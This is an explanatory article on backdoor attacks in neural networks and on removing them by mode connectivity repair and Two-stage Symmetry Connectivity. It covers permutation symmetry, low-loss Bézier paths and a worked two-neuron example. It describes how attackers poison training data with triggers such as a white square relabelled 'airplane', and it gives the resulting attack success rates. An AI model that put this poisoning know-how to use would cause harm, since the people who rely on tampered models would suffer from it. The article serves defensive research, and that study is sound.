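# Removing backdoors from neural networks with permutation symmetry and mode connectivity, with and without labels

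## Backdoors, purification and learning without labels

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker implants in a neural network during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Purification changes the trained network's weights (the numbers set by training) so that the backdoor no longer works. One family of methods builds a path through the space of possible weights, trains the path on a few trusted samples so that accuracy stays high along it, and takes a new model from a point on it. Mode connectivity repair (MCR), from 2020, is one of these methods. Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), from 2025, adds a step that reorders the network's neurons, and has also been applied to networks trained without class labels.

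*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the backdoor threat in terms that later work has largely kept. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay an outside service to do it, or download a trained model and adapt it. In both cases, someone else has had control of the weights. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limits when they carried a trigger, a sticker such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. Testing such a model on held-out images doesn't reveal the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger. The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task. After the researchers adapted a U.S. sign classifier to Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

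*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, the better-known way of fooling a classifier. An adversarial example is a modification computed for one image. It works on models that nobody has tampered with, but has little effect when copied onto another image. A backdoor trigger makes a model assign arbitrary images to the attacker's chosen class, but only if someone has tampered with the model.

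### One attack from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced TSC, includes a simple attack on this dataset. The attacker takes 5% of the training images, or 2,500, paints a white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". Someone then trains an image classifier on the whole set in the ordinary way. Only the square predicts the label of the altered images, so the network learns to associate it with "airplane", along with the features of real airplanes.

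Clean accuracy (ACC), the share of untriggered test images that the network classifies correctly, was 92.64%, against 93.12% for a network that the same researchers trained without any poison. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's target class, was 88.74%. When the poisoning rate (the share of training samples that the attacker has altered) was 1%, or 500 images, the ASR was still 74.73%, and ACC was no lower than in the unpoisoned network.

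*Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, removes images of the target class before computing the attack success rate (ASR). If the target class is airplane, a model that classifies an airplane with a white square on it as an airplane is correct. Counting such images as successes for the attacker would give even a perfect classifier an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10.

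### How the backdoor gets in

The white-square attack is a form of data poisoning, in which the attacker can only add samples to the training set. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, an attacker who runs the training can also change the learning rate or batch size, or even set weights by hand. The Input-aware attack, which Peng and colleagues include in their tests, uses this control to train a second network alongside the classifier. The second network generates a different trigger for each image, so a defender has no fixed pattern to look for.

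Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. The white-square attack relabels its images, so anyone who checks the images labeled as airplanes will find frogs among them. A clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. However, the network can then learn from the airplanes themselves instead of the trigger. To make this harder, one such attack, LC, distorts the images with adversarial perturbations before adding its pattern.

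A clean-label attack can alter no more images than the target class contains, which on CIFAR-10 is 10% of the training set. When Peng and colleagues ran SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a faint wave pattern, at a 10% rate, ACC dropped to 84.48%, from 93.29% at a 5% rate, presumably because every airplane in the training set carried the wave. At low rates these attacks can fail even without a defence, and a low ASR after purification is then little evidence that the purification worked. On ImageNet100, a 100-class selection from a large photo collection, LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate reached an ASR of only 0.61% with no defence.

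Triggers have become harder to see. The Blended attack mixes a Hello Kitty picture into the whole image at 20% strength, and other attacks warp the image slightly or hide a pattern in its frequencies.

### What the defender has to work with

In this literature, the defender has a trained model but does not know the trigger or the target class. The defender also has a small set of clean samples, which are trusted to be free of triggers. Wang and colleagues point out that discarding the model is often impractical, because the user may lack the original training data or may depend on a particular pre-trained model that has no substitute. The clean samples are too few to train a good replacement from scratch.

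In most of their experiments, Peng and colleagues give the defender 5% of the clean training set. They add their own assumptions that the backdoor is in the weights of a standard network, not in an extra malicious component, and that the defender can rerun the original training procedure. For a classifier, this requires knowing details such as the optimiser and the loss function.

The paper argues that the second assumption can hold even if the attacker ran the training, because the defender needs to know only the legitimate part of the procedure. Public models usually come with a description of how their makers trained them, and inside an organisation with one malicious member, the others still know the basic procedure. This seems reasonable for openly documented image models, but it would not hold for a model whose developer publishes neither the method nor anything like the training data.

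### Purification among other defences

Backdoor defences act at different stages. Some filter the training data. For example, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for poisoned samples by clustering the network's activations on training images. This requires the poisoned training set, which the buyer of a finished model does not have. Detection methods test only whether a given model contains a backdoor. Input filters run alongside the deployed model and block queries that seem to carry a trigger, but the backdoor stays in the weights, so anyone who uses the model without the filter remains exposed. Purification is the only one of these defences that modifies the model.

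A defence can combine detection and repair. Neural Cleanse first checks a model for a backdoor and repairs the model only if it detects one. When Peng and colleagues tested defences on models without backdoors, Neural Cleanse left accuracy unchanged, while every other defence they tried reduced it. But Neural Cleanse also leaves in place any backdoor it fails to detect.

### Six purification methods, and where they use labels

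Later comparisons test MCR and TSC against six other methods, all of which use the correct class of each clean image, though not all at the same stage.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) relies on the observation that triggered inputs activate neurons that are nearly inactive on clean ones. The method runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by average activity, and deletes the least active first until accuracy drops too far. It then fine-tunes the remaining network by training it a little further on clean data. The stopping rule and the fine-tuning need labels, but the ranking does not.

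Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images from all other classes to that class. If the pattern for one class is much smaller than the others, Wang and colleagues treat it as the trigger. One of their repairs, called unlearning, trains the network on correctly labelled images with the pattern added.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that are most sensitive to small changes in their weights. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, scale each neuron's weights slightly up or down, choosing the changes that most increase the classification error on clean images. Computing this error requires labels. With these changes, backdoored networks tend to predict the attacker's target class even without the trigger. A ResNet-18, a common image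 classifier, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to consider for pruning, which helps to explain why 500 clean images were enough.

Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) drops the search for a target class. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the defender's problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

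Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, the $x_i$ are the clean images, the $y_i$ are their correct labels, $\delta$ is a single disturbance of size at most $C$ added to every image, and $L$ is the classification loss. The inner step finds the disturbance that raises the loss most across the whole set, which is roughly what a trigger is. The outer step changes the weights until that disturbance has little effect. Both steps need the correct labels.

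FT-SAM, by Zhu and colleagues, addresses a weakness of plain fine-tuning. A backdoored model already fits clean data well, so further training on clean data barely changes its weights. In one test with the Blended attack, fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. FT-SAM first shifts the weights, within a limit, in the direction that most increases the loss, and then updates the model to reduce the loss at the shifted weights. It allows larger shifts for larger weights because neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. The loss is again cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving low probability to the correct class.

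*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), or SAU, perturbs clean images so that they mislead the original model and the model under repair in the same way, then trains the model under repair to stop making these shared mistakes. It also uses class labels. Its results show a limit of ASR, which does not measure whether the trigger still causes images to be misclassified into classes other than the attacker's. In one set of experiments against the BadNets attack, SAU reduced the ASR from 99.98% to zero, but the repaired model classified only 6.27% of triggered images correctly, and its ACC was 39.95%.

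### Encoders that learn without class labels

Many image models now begin as encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Users later build their own classifiers on those features. Developers often train encoders with contrastive learning, which pulls the features of matching items together and pushes those of non-matching items apart. This requires information about which items match, but no class labels.

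SimCLR, which researchers at Google published in 2020, makes the matches itself. It takes a batch of images and produces two random variants of each, for instance by cropping and by changing the colours. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the features of two variants of one image, the loss for that pair is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

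where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far, and the sum runs over every other variant in the batch. The loss is small when $z_i$ lies much closer to its partner than to anything else.

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Training makes each image's features similar to those of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch.

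An encoder outputs features, not classes, so ACC and ASR can be measured only after something turns those features into predictions. A linear probe does this by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its features, using labelled images from a downstream task. Zero-shot classification, which CLIP makes possible, requires no classifier training. It encodes the name of each class and assigns an image to the class whose name has the nearest features. An attacker who corrupts the encoder can affect both methods, because the trigger changes the features before any classifier uses them.

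None of the six methods above works directly on a bare encoder, because there is no label $y_i$ to put into the loss. A defender could first attach a classifier and repair the two together, but this requires labels and doesn't help when the model will be used zero-shot.

### What "without labels" can mean

"Without labels" covers three different claims. The narrowest is that a repair uses no class labels. This is true of TSC on SimCLR encoders but not in general, because TSC trains its path with the same procedure that produced the original model. For an ordinary classifier, that procedure is cross-entropy training, which requires the correct class of each clean sample, as I-BAU does. Peng and colleagues describe TSC as independent of the data format, which is more accurate than saying it works without labels.

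The experiments with these methods do not support the claim that the repair needs no supervision of any kind. Captions are supervision, because someone had to write them, and "a truck parked by a barn" gives the network more information than the label "truck" would. SimCLR comes closer to working without supervision, although its designers chose which changes to an image should leave its features unchanged. The defender also relies on someone knowing that the clean samples carry no triggers, and looking at the images is not enough to rule out invisible ones.

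How many samples a method needs is a separate question from whether it needs labels. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU can still work with 100 clean images, all of them labelled. Peng and colleagues repair CLIP without class labels, but they train on all of MS-COCO, a public collection of roughly 120,000 images with five captions each. That is about 0.03% of the data used to train CLIP, but still far more than many users who download a model would have.

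## Permutation symmetry and low-loss paths between networks

MCR and TSC both search for a repaired network along a curve through weight space, where each point is one setting of a network's weights. The same network appears at a vast number of points in this space, because reordering its neurons doesn't change what it computes. There is usually a path between separately trained networks along which accuracy barely changes, even though the networks look isolated from one another.

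### Reordering neurons

Suppose a network has one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron computes ReLU($x$) and the second computes ReLU($-x$). ReLU is a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the second neuron's value plus three times the first's. An input of 2 gives 6, and an input of −2 gives 2.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) and its outgoing weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The first neuron now computes ReLU($-x$), the second computes ReLU($x$), and the output is the first plus three times the second. The network is at a different point in weight space, but it gives the same output as before for every input.

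The two copies compute the same function, but their incoming weights average to (0, 0). Both hidden neurons in the averaged network therefore always output zero, and so does the network.

For a network with $L$ layers and weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, the general rule is

$$W_l \;\to\; P_l\, W_l\, P_{l-1}^{\top}$$

Each $P_l$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $P_l$ reorders the neurons of layer $l$, and $P_{l-1}^{\top}$ rearranges their incoming connections to match the new order of the layer below. The network's inputs and final outputs keep their order, so $P_0$ and $P_L$ are identity matrices. In a convolutional network, the permutations reorder whole channels.

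With two layers and an activation function $\sigma$, the reordered network computes

$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x)=W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

The first step requires that applying $\sigma$ before or after reordering the values gives the same result. This is true of any element-wise activation, which applies the same function to each neuron's value separately. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) introduces an activation that lacks this property. The activation multiplies each neuron's value by a factor that depends on a fixed random mixture of all the values in the layer. Each position has its own mixture, so swapping two neurons changes the output.

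A layer of 512 neurons can be ordered in 512! ways, or about 3.5 × 10^1166, so a network with three such layers has about 10^3,500 equivalent copies. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the number for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, as 10^55,109, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

Networks also have symmetries other than permutation. For example, doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) gives a reason to treat permutation separately. Permuting the neurons of an untrained network and then running the same training gives the original trained network with the same permutation. Ordinary training can therefore reach every permuted copy, and the random starting weights determine which one it finds. According to the paper, standard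 training does not produce rescaled copies, so someone has to construct them deliberately.

### Alignment and unalignment

Two training runs can learn much the same features but in different neurons. Alignment reorders the neurons of one network to match those of the other as closely as possible. Peng and colleagues match the neurons by comparing their activations.

The method aims to pair each neuron in a given layer of network A with exactly one neuron in the same layer of network B, so that the total correlation between paired neurons is as high as possible. It runs the same inputs through both networks, records how strongly each neuron in the layer responds to each input, and computes the correlation between every neuron in A and every neuron in B. For a layer of 512 neurons, this gives a 512 × 512 table.

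Repeatedly choosing the most correlated remaining pair does not always give the highest total correlation. Suppose the first neuron in A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the first and second neurons in B, while the second neuron in A has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1. Choosing the 0.9 pair first leaves only the 0.1 pair, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Finding the pairing with the highest total is called the assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, solves it without checking all 512! pairings.

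The problem can also take the form of a distance to minimise:

$$\hat P_l=\arg\min_{P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|x^{A}_{i,l}-P\,x^{B}_{i,l}\big\|^2$$

Here $x^{A}_{i,l}$ is the vector of activations of layer $l$ in network A on input $i$. Reordering a vector's entries does not change its length, so when the square is expanded, only the inner product of the two networks' activations depends on $P$. If each neuron's activations are standardised to mean zero and equal variance, maximising this product is the same as maximising the total correlation. Ainsworth and colleagues tried both versions and found they worked equally well.

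This calculation doesn't use class labels, so a defender can align two networks with unlabelled images. Ainsworth and colleagues also describe a method that matches the weights directly, without any data. Matching weights is harder because reordering one layer also changes the weight matrix of the next. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution even roughly close to the best one in networks of more than two layers (assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do). Their approximate method improves one layer at a time, takes seconds, and did about as well as matching activations in their tests.

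Unalignment uses the same formula with the minimum replaced by a maximum. Peng and colleagues apply it to a backdoored model and a copy of itself:

$$P'_l=\arg\max_{P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|x_{i,l}-P\,x_{i,l}\big\|^2$$

Minimising this distance would leave every neuron in place, since the distance would then be zero. Maximising it fills each position with a neuron that responds as differently as possible from the original, with every neuron used exactly once. The Hungarian algorithm also solves this problem once the signs of the scores are reversed. In the network with two hidden neurons, the solution is to swap them.

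The unaligned copy gives the same output as the original for every input, including triggered ones, so unalignment alone leaves the backdoor intact. It changes which networks lie between the original and the copy. Peng and colleagues intend it to move the copy into a different loss basin, a region of weight space in which models can be averaged without a large rise in loss. However, the formula maximises a distance between activations, not the loss of the networks in between, so a large rise in loss is likely but not guaranteed.

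### Paths with low loss

Mode connectivity is the existence of a path in weight space between two trained networks along which the loss stays low. If the path is a straight line, the networks are linearly mode connected. The usual measure for a straight line is the loss barrier,

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks with about the same loss $L$. A barrier of zero means that no network on the line is worse than the average of the two ends.

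Straight lines between independently trained networks usually have high barriers. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For the convolutional network VGG-16, the test error at the middle of the line was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. For two designs with shortcut connections between layers, the highest errors along the line were 80% and 66%.

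But Garipov and colleagues found that a path with a single bend could avoid the high loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training loss and test error were nearly constant along such a path between two 164-layer networks.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently made the same discovery in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method that chemists developed. The method represents the path as a chain of intermediate networks joined by imaginary springs. Each network moves downhill on the loss, but only at right angles to the path, while the springs act only along the path and keep the networks from bunching together. MCR and TSC use the simpler approach of Garipov and colleagues.

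### Training a Bézier curve

The path in both repair methods is a quadratic Bézier curve:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_{AB}+t^2\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The curve starts at $\theta_A$ when $t=0$ and ends at $\theta_B$ when $t=1$. The bend, $\theta_{AB}$, is a third complete set of weights that pulls the curve towards it. At $t=0.5$, the network's weights are 25% $\theta_A$, 50% $\theta_{AB}$ and 25% $\theta_B$.

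Training starts with the bend at a reasonable position, such as halfway between the endpoints. Each step draws a random $t$ between 0 and 1, computes the weights $\theta(t)$, and measures that network's loss on a batch of data. It then updates the bend to reduce this loss, keeping the endpoints fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient for the bend is the ordinary gradient at $\theta(t)$ multiplied by $2t(1-t)$. This factor is 0.5 in the middle of the curve and only 0.18 at $t=0.1$, so networks near the middle have the most effect on the bend.

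Over many steps, this minimises the average loss for $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This average can differ from the average over the curve's length, because equal steps in $t$ can cover unequal distances. Garipov and colleagues could not compute the gradient of the length-based average for a Bézier curve, but they measured both averages on their trained curves and found them very close.

The procedure works with any loss that the original training could have used, so it needs class labels only when that loss does. The result depends only on the data in the batches. If these contain no triggered inputs, nothing in the training preserves the backdoor along the curve, and the repair methods depend on this.

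They also depend on the curve containing networks that differ in more than the arrangement of their weights. If every network on it computed the same function, none could be free of the backdoor. Garipov and colleagues tested for such differences by combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of another network on the curve, which would gain nothing if the two always agreed. On CIFAR-100, the combined error began to fall at about $t=0.1$, and from $t=0.4$ it was as low as when they combined the two independently trained endpoints.

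There is also more than one low-loss path between the same endpoints. In one VGG-16 experiment, Garipov and colleagues used different random seeds to train two paths, each made of two straight segments. The bends started at the same point but ended up 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart. Low loss on clean data therefore does not determine a single path, so a defender who repeats the procedure may get a different repaired network.

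### The conjecture of Entezari and colleagues

In 2020, Tatro and colleagues combined alignment with curves of this kind and found that aligning two networks first improved the path between them. They presented their theorem as covering quadratic curves, but Peng and colleagues note that it applies only to straight lines.

The following year, Entezari and colleagues proposed that curves might not be necessary. Ainsworth and colleagues state the conjecture as follows. Most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method) belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that there is no barrier on the straight line between any two of them. If this is right, trained networks appear isolated mostly because their neurons are ordered differently.

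Git Re-Basin provided the best-known evidence. Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately, aligned them, and measured the barrier between them. The barrier was zero on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and between two wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. They believed the CIFAR-10 result was the first of its kind for ResNets. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%.

Lim and colleagues built networks without permutation symmetry. They fixed some of each neuron's incoming weights at random constants, choosing a different set of weights for each neuron so that no two neurons were interchangeable. Pairs of these networks could be averaged without alignment, and the barriers between them were lower than those between ordinary networks aligned with Git Re-Basin. This supports the idea that neuron order causes much of the barrier. It also suggests either that Git Re-Basin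 doesn't always find the best ordering or that other symmetries matter.

In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain why some other ways of breaking the symmetry don't have this effect. The inputs to a layer usually vary in far fewer directions than the layer has input connections. A neuron that receives no input from a certain pixel may therefore still recover its value from neighbouring pixels. Two neurons with different fixed weights can then compute the same features on real data, even though they would differ on arbitrary inputs. Bürgin and colleagues measure how large a neuron's trainable weights must be to compute a given feature. If the required size is similar for every neuron, training can still put the feature in any of them, and the symmetry survives in practice. If it varies a lot, training tends to put each feature in the same neuron in every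 run.

### Where the conjecture fails or remains unproven

How well alignment works depends heavily on network width. In Git Re-Basin, ResNet-20 networks of the standard size did not become linearly connected after alignment, and the barrier shrank towards zero only as the layers got wider. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, stress that the original result used networks 16 to 32 times the usual width and a particular kind of normalisation between layers. After Git Re-Basin, Jordan and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of normalisation and to networks with none. In Kiss and colleagues' own ResNet-20 experiments, the barriers remained large after alignment at both the standard width and twice that width.

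Alignment has a real effect in wide networks. Kiss and colleagues moved a network of 16 times the standard width a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner, and its accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards an unaligned partner reduced accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference.

The failures in thin networks do not strictly refute the conjecture because, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, there are too many orderings for a failed search to rule out a suitable one. They suspect that permutations are only part of the explanation. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect with a low-loss line. SGD did not produce these solutions, so they are compatible with the conjecture, but they show that linear connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

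Proofs exist for restricted cases. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, cite a 2023 result by Ferbach and colleagues that wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability. Their own paper studies the shape of the set of perfect solutions, starting with networks that have no activation function. Such a network multiplies its input by $l$ matrices, which they assume to be square and invertible. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring matrices leaves the product unchanged. Invertible matrices with positive determinants are disconnected from those with negative determinants, because any continuous path between them passes through a matrix with determinant zero, which is not invertible. There are $l-1$ places to insert a matrix, so the solutions form $2^{l-1}$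 disconnected pieces. Swapping two neurons reverses the sign of a determinant, which moves a solution to another piece. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that any two solutions are connected after a suitable reordering of neurons, though not necessarily by a straight line, provided that each layer has at least two neurons.

They also derive cases in which the barrier on a straight line has no upper limit. Rescaling can cause this. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, and the correct product is 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are both perfect, but their average is (50.5, 0.505), whose product is about 25.5. Replacing 100 with a larger number, and 0.01 with its reciprocal, can make the error arbitrarily large. This is a serious problem for any claim about all solutions, but less so for the conjecture, which is about solutions that ordinary training finds.

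The repair methods do not need the full conjecture to hold. The classifiers in backdoor experiments are mostly of ordinary width, and it would be risky to assume that aligned versions of them can be averaged. MCR and TSC train a curve between networks instead. The first curve in TSC joins a network to a reordered copy of itself, so restoring the original order would certainly remove the barrier.

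### Transformers and the choice of optimiser

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image encoders, have symmetries beyond the reordering of neurons. An attention layer compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, by taking their inner products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and applying the matching inverse transformation to the keys leaves these products unchanged. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) lists these transformations alongside the reordering of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer.

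In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) considered a wider class of symmetries and reported the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained Vision Transformers and between GPT-2 language models. Their method rewrites both networks in a standard form, then learns how to reorder the attention heads and neurons and how to rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

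Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, found that alignment still left a noticeable barrier between small GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters. On five text datasets, the barrier along the straight line was between 0.26 and 0.45 for models trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Adding one trainable bend, as Garipov and colleagues had done, lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.06. Results for a newer optimiser, Muon, were similar. For transformers of this size, alignment with a trained bend lowers the barrier more than alignment alone, but the experiments do not show whether this is true of models thousands of times larger.

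Zhang and colleagues mainly studied whether the optimiser affects which solutions are connected. Different optimisers tend to find different kinds of solution. With weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, AdamW in effect limits the size of the largest individual weight, while Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector. They prove that, in two-layer ReLU networks, the solutions satisfying one optimiser's limit form a connected set if the network is wide enough. The required width can be enormous because it depends on how many different subsets of the training examples a neuron can be active on.

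In narrow networks, the choice of optimiser can determine whether a low-loss path exists between two solutions. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset and a network with two hidden neurons for which any two AdamW solutions are connected without loss, after reordering the neurons if necessary, and so are any two Muon solutions. However, every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least 0.5. They did not see such a separation in GPT-2. On one path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the loss was 3.51 at one end and 3.48 at the other, and it never exceeded 3.55 at the points they reported in between.

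## How the two repair methods work, step by step

Both repair methods train a Bézier curve on clean samples and keep one network from it. MCR uses two trained networks, or one network and its fine-tuned copy, as the ends of the curve. TSC uses the backdoored network and a copy with its neurons in a different order, then trains a second curve to recover the accuracy lost on the first.

### Mode connectivity repair

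*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced MCR, which requires two networks of the same design, both possibly tampered with, and a small set of clean images. The user makes the two networks the endpoints of a quadratic Bézier curve, trains the curve's middle control point on the clean images, and takes the network at a chosen position $t$ along the curve as the repaired model. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

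In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained both networks on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the bottom-right corner. They then trained each curve on between 50 and 2,500 clean images from the original test set, using the cross-entropy loss for 100 epochs, or passes through those images. They kept 5,000 other test images for measuring the results.

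Peng and colleagues write the curve in a form that makes it easier to see what training contributes:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_A+t\,\theta_B+2t(1-t)\,\tilde\theta$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the displacement of the bend from the midpoint between the ends. If the bend starts at the midpoint, the displacement is zero and the curve is a straight line. After training, the network at $t=0.1$ is 90% of the first network plus 10% of the second, plus 0.18 times the displacement.

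The choice of $t$ is a compromise between keeping clean accuracy and removing the backdoor. Clean accuracy is usually lowest near $t=0.5$, the point furthest from both original networks, but a network too close to either end still has the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues report their main results at $t=0.1$ for one combination of network and dataset, at 0.2 for two others and at 0.7 for a fourth. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate at each point, so they have no direct way to find the best $t$ for a new model.

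Most defenders have only one model. Zhao and colleagues propose that they fine-tune a copy of it on clean data and use the copy as the other end of the curve. In their CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 2,000 images disabled the trigger by itself. With a curve trained on 250 images, the attack failed completely at $t=0.25$, but clean accuracy was lower there than at the fine-tuned end. A defender in this position would have done better to use the fine-tuned copy without training a curve.

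Fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor in place, and a curve from the original model to the fine-tuned copy may not remove it either. Peng and colleagues show this for SSBA, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image. The loss on poisoned data stayed low along the whole curve, so every network on it still responded to the trigger. They attribute this to the model and its fine-tuned copy lying in the same loss basin.

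### A backdoor in two neurons

A very small network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units, ReLU($x_1$) and ReLU($x_2$). The output weights are (1, −3), so the output is the first unit minus three times the second. The network classifies an input as positive if the output is more than 0.5.

The correct answer depends only on $x_1$. It is positive when $x_1$ is 1 and negative when $x_1$ is 0. The trigger is $x_2$, which is always 0 in clean data. The clean input (1, 0) gives an output of 1, and (0, 0) gives 0, so the network classifies both correctly. Adding the trigger to the positive input gives (1, 1), and the output becomes 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies a positive input as negative, as the attacker intended.

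When the defender fine-tunes a copy on clean data, the second unit (the trigger unit) outputs 0 for every input. The gradient for its output weight is multiplied by that 0, so the weight stays at −3. The gradients for its incoming weights are also zero, because standard software treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0. Fine-tuning may adjust the first unit, but it can't change the trigger unit unless it also uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights whether or not they affect the loss.

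MCR then builds a curve between two networks with identical trigger units. The bend starts halfway between them, so it has the same trigger unit, and clean data again provides no gradient to change that unit. Every point on the curve therefore subtracts 3 when the trigger is present. As long as the clean input (1, 0) gives an output near 1, the triggered input (1, 1) gives an output near −2.

Real backdoors are rarely this separate from the rest of the network. Their neurons usually respond a little to clean images and share connections with useful neurons, so fine-tuning can affect them. The example is an extreme case in which the clean data contains no information about the backdoor.

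### Swapping the neurons

Now suppose the defender swaps the copy's two hidden units instead of fine-tuning it. The first unit in the copy is then ReLU($x_2$), the second is ReLU($x_1$), and the output weights are (−3, 1). The copy behaves exactly like the original, so it still has the backdoor.

Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, all four hidden weights are 0.5 and the output weights are (−1, −1). For the clean input (1, 0), each hidden unit gives 0.5 and the output is −1, so the network misclassifies it. A test on clean data can therefore detect a problem here, which it could not do on the curve to the fine-tuned copy.

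One bend that solves the problem keeps the hidden weights at 0.5 and has output weights of (3, 3). At $t=0.5$, each output weight is then $0.25(1) + 0.5(3) + 0.25(-3) = 1$. The clean input (1, 0) gives the correct output, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The triggered input (1, 1) makes each hidden unit output 1, for a total of 2, so the network classifies it as positive. The backdoor is gone because both hidden units now respond equally to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no separate unit detects the trigger and subtracts from the output.

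With this bend, the network gives exactly the right output for clean inputs at every point on the curve, but its response to the trigger varies:

| $t$ | Clean (1, 0), should be positive | Triggered (1, 1), should be positive | Triggered (0, 1), should be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.56 | −1.56 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

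The backdoor works at $t=0.1$ and fails from about $t=0.19$ onwards. But at $t=0.4$ and $t=0.5$ the network makes a new error by classifying (0, 1), a negative input with the trigger added, as positive. The attacker wanted triggered inputs classified as negative, so this error doesn't count towards the attack success rate. At $t=0.25$ the network happens to ignore $x_2$ and classifies every input correctly, but the defender can't discover this from clean data because all the networks in the table perform equally well on it.

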